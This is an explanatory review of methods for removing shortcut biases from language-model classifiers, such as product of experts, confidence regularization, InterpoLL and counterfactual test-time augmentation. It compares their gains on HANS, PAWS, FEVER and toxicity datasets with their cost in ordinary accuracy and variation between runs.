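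Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The difference is visible only in the answers a language model writes after training on the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none included enough measurements of such answers. Shen and colleagues did compare answers written after training, but they did not measure factual accuracy or confidence, so it is still unknown whether a length expert has the same side effect as a length penalty.

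### Bias-only methods on generative models

The reward-model experiments extend product of experts well beyond BERT, to the generative language models LLaMA and BLOOMZ. But they use these models to score answers, and they don't test the NLI, fact-verification or paraphrase cues that the other bias-only methods target.

Korakakis and colleagues did test those cues on the generative models T5 and GPT-2, but only with ordinary training and their own method, InterpoLL. Product of experts and confidence regularization appear only in their comparison on BERT. InterpoLL does use a weak model, TinyBERT, to sort the training examples. If TinyBERT classifies an example correctly, InterpoLL mixes its internal representation with that of an example that has the same label but that TinyBERT got wrong:

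z = (1 − λ) · f(xᵢ) + λ · f(xⱼ).

Here f is the main model's encoder, xᵢ is the easy example, xⱼ is the hard one, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The main model then learns to predict the shared label from z, in which the cue is weaker. TinyBERT's probabilities never enter the loss, so the results show that a weak model can help to debias T5 and GPT-2, but they don't show that the product or reweighting would.

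Accuracy on HANS rose from 78.9% to 84.5% for the 3-billion-parameter T5 and from 70.8% to 77.4% for GPT-2 large. On PAWS, it rose from 51.2% to 65.1% for T5 and from 47.5% to 59.6% for GPT-2 large. These gains are about as large as those for BERT-large, but T5 and GPT-2 large are small and old by current standards.

Newer studies leave the same gap. Ravuru and Srivastava included product of experts in their 2026 comparison, where it raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) improves larger models on both HANS and PAWS, but by intervening on the training data. A rival method built on prior knowledge of the bias made its model worse on PAWS. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that large models do much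 worse on examples that combine three or five simple cues than on HANS. It also reports that existing debiasing methods help, but that performance with five cues remains poor.

### Editing the shortcut out of the test input

Retraining a large model is expensive, and users often have no access to its weights. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and edit its input. For each possible value s of a known shortcut, an editor rewrites the input so that the shortcut has that value. The model M classifies every version, and the method averages the results:

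f(x) = Σₛ w(s) · M(x with the shortcut set to s).

Because every input goes through the same set of edits, the value it started with no longer affects the answer.

The analysis relies on the same independence assumption as product of experts. Under that assumption, the model's log-odds are the correct log-odds plus a constant that depends on the shortcut's value. Suppose the task is to tell attorneys from paralegals, and gender matched occupation for 95% of the training biographies. If the rest of a biography gives "attorney" a probability of 0.80, the model will give 0.99 to the version with one gender and 0.17 to the version with the other. The average is 0.58. If the rest of the biography gives a probability of 0.20 instead, the average is 0.42.

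Equal weights thus rank biographies correctly but make the probabilities underconfident. To correct this, Matton and colleagues weight each version by the probability the language model assigns to its text. This works only if the model's text probabilities match the data its classifications come from, so their full method, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabeled data and returns to equal weights if any fails.

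They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on the occupation task and on grading mathematical solutions. In the grading task, the shortcut was a sentence stating the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". The fine-tuning data had a shortcut strength of 95%, and the test data reversed the association. The models were trained to predict either every token of the training examples or only the label. The table gives AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

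| Task | Tokens learned | No correction | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuning on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math grading | All | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Math grading | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation | All | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

On occupations, editing ranks examples about as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. On math grading, it does better than fine-tuning in one setting and 11 points worse in the other, where balanced data gives its best result. The edited models' probabilities are less reliable in the label-only setting, with calibration errors of about 0.15 on both tasks, roughly twice those of the models trained on balanced data.

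The shortcut also affects models not fine-tuned for the task. On math grading, they scored 0.113 when the user's opinion was usually wrong, and Select-CTTA raised this to 0.609. On occupations, the gain was small, from 0.762 to 0.792.

The method requires that someone can list the shortcut's possible values and edit the shortcut without changing the correct label. A sentence of opinion meets both conditions, and simple rules were enough to replace it. Changing the gender in a biography required another language model, Claude Opus. Editing a cue such as "no" in an NLI hypothesis often changes the correct label. Matton and colleagues did not include a bias-only method in their comparison.

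## What the methods cost in ordinary accuracy

Debiasing usually lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. For BERT the loss is often one or two percentage points, but it ranges from nothing to more than ten. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is an acceptable consequence of the model no longer relying on a cue or a sign that it has picked up a new bias.

### Two reasons to expect a loss

A cue that predicts the label in the training data also predicts it in ordinary test data, so a model that stops using the cue loses some accuracy there. Suppose a task has two labels and a cue points to the right one in 80% of ordinary examples. A model that relies on the rest of the input is right 95% of the time in the four fifths of examples where that input is clear, but only 60% of the time in the fifth where it is unclear. The best strategy on ordinary data is to follow the cue in the unclear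 examples and ignore it in the others.

| Test data | Follows the cue when unsure | Never uses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cue right 80% of the time | 92% | 88% |
| Cue random | 86% | 88% |
| Cue always wrong | 76% | 88% |

The model that never uses the cue loses 4 points on ordinary data, although nothing is wrong with it. The loss comes entirely from the unclear examples, so a weaker model, which would find more examples unclear, should lose more. If half the examples were unclear, the loss would be 10 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected some loss for this reason, and their results fit this pattern, with much larger losses for InferSent than for BERT.

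Debiasing also leaves the main model with less to learn from. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar counted the validation examples that an ordinary BERT and a bias-only BERT both classify correctly. These made up 55% of MNLI and 63% of FEVER. If the training sets are similar, product of experts and reweighting reduce the influence of more than half the training data to some degree.

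Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, trained a small network to give more weight to examples on which the main model has a high loss. They added a constant to every weight so that easy examples still counted. When they removed the constant, out-of-distribution accuracy stayed about the same, but ordinary accuracy fell considerably more. Discarding the easy examples therefore lowered ordinary accuracy without making the model more robust. Their method doesn't use a bias-only model, but the same reasoning applies to any method that gives easy examples very small weights.

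More training data could make up for the discounted examples. It would reduce the accuracy lost by giving up the cue only if fewer examples were then ambiguous to the model without it.

### Adding the bias-only model back

*Mind the Trade-off* showed that product-of-experts training lowers MNLI accuracy mostly on examples that the bias-only model gets right. Multiplying the debiased model's predictions by the bias-only model's at test time restores MNLI accuracy but undoes the gain on HANS.

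A made-up pair shows why both happen. Suppose the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The main model assigns 0.40 to entailment, 0.45 to neutral and 0.15 to contradiction, while the bias-only model assigns 0.80 to entailment and 0.10 to each of the others. The main model alone predicts neutral, but multiplying the two models' probabilities and renormalizing gives entailment 0.84. On MNLI that answer is usually right, because most pairs with complete overlap are entailments. On HANS only half of them are, so the same multiplication turns many correct answers into wrong ones.

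The recovery on MNLI is unsurprising, since training fits the product of the two models to MNLI's labels. But it shows that the main model had not become worse at inference in general, because a bias-only model that receives only overlap features could not have made up for such a loss.

The main model may fail on these examples because it no longer uses the cue, or because it trained on them too little to learn another way of solving them. The test does not distinguish between these two explanations for the lost accuracy, since both concern the same examples.

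### Ten methods on the same tasks

Korakakis and colleagues provide the broadest comparison under one protocol, training BERT with ten debiasing methods and five random seeds for each. The table gives ordinary accuracy, then accuracy on the out-of-distribution test. The last column averages the stress tests for the three tasks. InterpoLL, their own method, mixes easy examples with hard ones.

| Training | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / Symmetric | Quora / PAWS | Stress tests |
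|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% / 62.4% | 88.4% / 55.9% | 90.2% / 33.8% | 63.1% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% / 69.7% | 86.5% / 61.9% | 89.1% / 51.3% | 63.1% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 83.8% / 71.8% | 85.6% / 62.1% | 88.3% / 53.2% | 64.0% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7% / 71.9% | 87.1% / 62.4% | 89.8% / 52.7% | 63.9% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% / 75.6% | 87.8% / 68.7% | 89.8% / 56.9% | 68.9% |

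All ten methods scored below ordinary training on all three ordinary test sets, though some of the differences are too small to matter. Confidence regularization lost 0.2 points on MNLI, which is well within the variation between runs. But its loss of 1.3 points on FEVER is about five times the standard error, the typical error in a difference between two five-run averages. The product's losses of 1.1 to 1.9 points are at least three times the standard error on every task.

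The MNLI stress tests target several known weaknesses, including word overlap, negation and numerical reasoning. The product lost a point on them and gained about half a point on the stress tests for each of the other tasks. These changes are no larger than the variation between runs.

The losses were larger in toxicity classification. On FDCL18, a set of tweets labeled for abuse, the product raised accuracy from 35.6% to 53.1% on the minority group, the examples that do not follow the usual link between cue and label. Average accuracy fell from 81.3% to 69.5%, so accuracy on the remaining tweets must have fallen by more than 11.8 points. Confidence regularization did better on both measures, with 55.9% on the minority group and 76.3% on average, and InterpoLL did better still, with 61.2% and 78.8%.

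The trade-off was milder on CivilComments, a set of online comments, where the product raised minority accuracy from 63.5% to 69.6% and lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 83.8%. Confidence regularization gave 67.2% minority accuracy and 84.2% average accuracy.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the cue fails in practice. If a method loses L points on ordinary data and gains G points on data where the cue fails, it improves overall accuracy when the latter makes up more than L / (L + G) of the total. The next table gives this threshold for each pair of test sets.

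| Ordinary data and data where the cue fails | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI and HANS | 13% | 2% |
| FEVER and FEVER-Symmetric | 24% | 17% |
| Quora and PAWS | 6% | 2% |
| FDCL18 and its minority group | 40% | 20% |
| CivilComments and its minority group | 19% | 21% |

These shares are probably too low for HANS and PAWS, because the overlap cue rarely fails as often in real text as it does in those datasets. They also give every error equal weight. A developer who cares most about the minority group in toxicity classification could reasonably accept the loss in ordinary accuracy at a much lower share.

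The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than their baselines. Two other results in the paper call for caution. In a table measuring how easily a classifier can read shortcuts from each model's representations, all the figures for the product and another method, JTT, are identical, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. In another test, 5% label noise cut ordinary BERT's MNLI accuracy from 84.9% to 41.8%, an implausibly large drop for so little noise. However, neither result is part of the main comparison, and the MNLI losses for the product and confidence regularization are close to those that Utama and colleagues found.

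### Conflicting results on FEVER

Studies disagree more about FEVER. The table compares five that trained BERT with product of experts to correct for cues in the claim.

| Study | FEVER, ordinary to product | FEVER-Symmetric, ordinary to product |
|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 86.0% to 86.5% | 56.5% to 66.3% |
| *Mind the Trade-off* | 85.8% to 83.3% | 57.9% to 61.7% |
| Xiong and colleagues, without calibration | 87.1% to 84.0% | 56.5% to 62.0% |
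| *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* | not reported | 56.0% to 61.9% |
| Korakakis and colleagues | 88.4% to 86.5% | 55.9% to 61.9% |

Four of the five scores on the symmetric pairs lie between 61.7% and 62.0%. The fifth, 66.3% from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, is more than 4 points higher. Ordinary accuracy also rose slightly in their study, while it fell in the three others that report it. Joint training does not explain the difference, because Mendelson and Belinkov, whose score is among the lower four, also trained their main model jointly with a claim-only model. Their five runs had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give no spread for FEVER, so their result may come from a lucky run or from settings that the others did not reproduce. A better estimate for the product of experts on this task is a gain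 of 4 to 6 points on the symmetric pairs and a loss of 2 to 3 points in ordinary accuracy.

Copying scores from one paper to another can hide such conflicts. In their 2023 comparison, Korakakis and Vlachos listed the published score of 66.2% for the product of experts next to 55.1% for their own ordinary BERT, which made the gain look like 11 points. When Korakakis and colleagues ran the method themselves two years later, it gained 6 points. The 2023 table also gives 84.4% for the method's ordinary accuracy on FEVER, although Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 86.5%.

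Results for confidence regularization also conflict. It raised accuracy on ordinary FEVER data by 0.6 points in its original paper but lowered it by 1.3 in the 2025 comparison. The debiased models scored similarly, at 86.4% and 87.1%. Most of the difference comes from ordinary BERT, which scored 85.8% in the first study and 88.4% in the second. The method may therefore have seemed to work without lowering accuracy in the original paper partly because its baseline was weaker.

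On the symmetric pairs, confidence regularization gained 2.6 points in the original paper and 6.5 in the 2025 comparison, but only 0.2 in Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments. For the bias-only model, they used a BERT trained on 500 examples instead of a claim-only classifier. This may explain their smaller gain, since the bias-only model determines how much the method flattens its targets.

### Variation between runs

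Two runs of the same method can differ more on HANS than two different methods do. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models on MNLI, and on average, two of these models gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI development examples. But on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

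MNLI contains few pairs for which word overlap and sentence structure suggest different answers, so a model that relies on overlap can fit the training data about as well as one that uses some syntax. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many such solutions, and that the order of the examples and the classifier's starting weights determine which one it reaches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that runs that did well on such pairs and runs that failed lie in separate basins, or low regions, of the loss.

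The design of HANS amplifies these differences. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of a test score into two parts. Let c(i) be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. For N examples,

variance of accuracy = [ Σᵢ Var(c(i)) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(c(i), c(j)) ] / N².

The first sum comes from examples changing independently between runs, and the second from examples changing together. Zhou and colleagues found that the second contributes far more to the instability. HANS pairs come from templates, so a run that learns to handle one pair usually handles many others like it.

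In McCoy and colleagues' results, accuracy on the 5,000 non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. If the pairs had varied independently, the standard deviation would have been about 0.6 points, so for comparing runs, the 5,000 pairs provide only about as much information as 14 independent ones.

Five runs may not be enough for such a test. Mendelson and Belinkov's ordinary BERT averaged 38.9% on the same kind of pair, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so the average has a standard error of about 8 points. Scores for HANS as a whole vary less because the other categories are more stable. Tuning on HANS is another reason results differ between papers.

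After adjusting for test set size, Zhou and colleagues found that BERT's scores varied from run to run about 11 times as much on HANS as on MNLI, but slightly less on the hard subset of SNLI than on MNLI. A gain of 2 points on the hard subset is therefore better evidence of a real change than the same gain on HANS. Losses on ordinary data are also easier to measure than gains on HANS, because ordinary accuracy barely changes between runs.

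### A new bias or the loss of a cue

Utama and colleagues treat a loss of ordinary accuracy as a warning that the debiased model may have become biased in another direction. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues consider some loss natural when a model stops using a useful cue.

The pattern of errors can help decide between these views. A model that has only stopped using a cue should be about equally accurate whether the cue points to the right label or the wrong one. If the bias has reversed, the model should be less accurate when the cue points to the right label.

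Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, report results that seem to support the first view. They trained BERT on MNLI using product of experts, with TinyBERT as the bias-only model. Accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 29.3% to 62.2%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.5% to 71.6%, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.0%.

The debiased model still leaned towards entailment, despite its lower score on entailed pairs. It was more accurate on those pairs than on the others, and it answered "entailment" for about 55% of a test set in which half the pairs are entailments. Ordinary BERT scored 98.5% on entailed pairs largely by answering "entailment" whenever the words overlapped, and it gave the same answer for 71% of the non-entailed pairs. The debiased model's score is closer to what BERT can do without that cue. On PAWS, the product-of-experts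 model in *Mind the Trade-off* likewise still did better on duplicates (71.0%) than on non-duplicates (49.9%).

Reversal sometimes happens, as with Clark and colleagues' planted digits, but there it came from a bias-only model that was far too confident on some pairs. Removing a cue does not generally cause reversal.

Debiasing can also leave an existing bias in place. Rajaee and colleagues sorted SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. When that share was above zero but below 20%, ordinary BERT classified 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs correctly but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. They call this reverse word-overlap bias. None of the three debiasing methods they tested, including product of experts, corrected it. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than bias, because recognizing entailment between sentences that share few words requires more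 knowledge of synonyms.

If debiasing introduced a serious new bias, accuracy should also fall on unrelated datasets. Korakakis and colleagues tested this with GLUE-X, a collection of datasets from other sources. BERT averaged 69.3% after ordinary training and 69.5% with the product that uses TinyBERT. This suggests that the product doesn't harm or improve BERT's general ability much.

The evidence therefore favors the view that ordinary accuracy falls because the main model stops using a cue and has learned too little else to replace it. Utama and colleagues are still right that the loss is a bad sign, because a model that had learned more of the task would rely less on the cue.

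The size of the loss also varies by method. On FDCL18, product of experts lost 11.8 points on average and gained 17.5 on the minority group, while confidence regularization lost 5.0 and gained 20.3, and InterpoLL lost 2.5 and gained 25.6. Since the other two methods gained more on the minority group and lost much less on average, these results suggest that dropping the cue doesn't require a loss as large as that of product of experts. Much of that loss probably comes from how little the method trains on easy examples. Raising γ in debiased focal loss lowers ordinary accuracy in a similar way.

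A model's internal representations may still encode the cue even when its answers depend on it less. Mendelson and Belinkov found that a simple classifier could usually detect word overlap and negation more easily from the representations of debiased models than from those of ordinary BERT.
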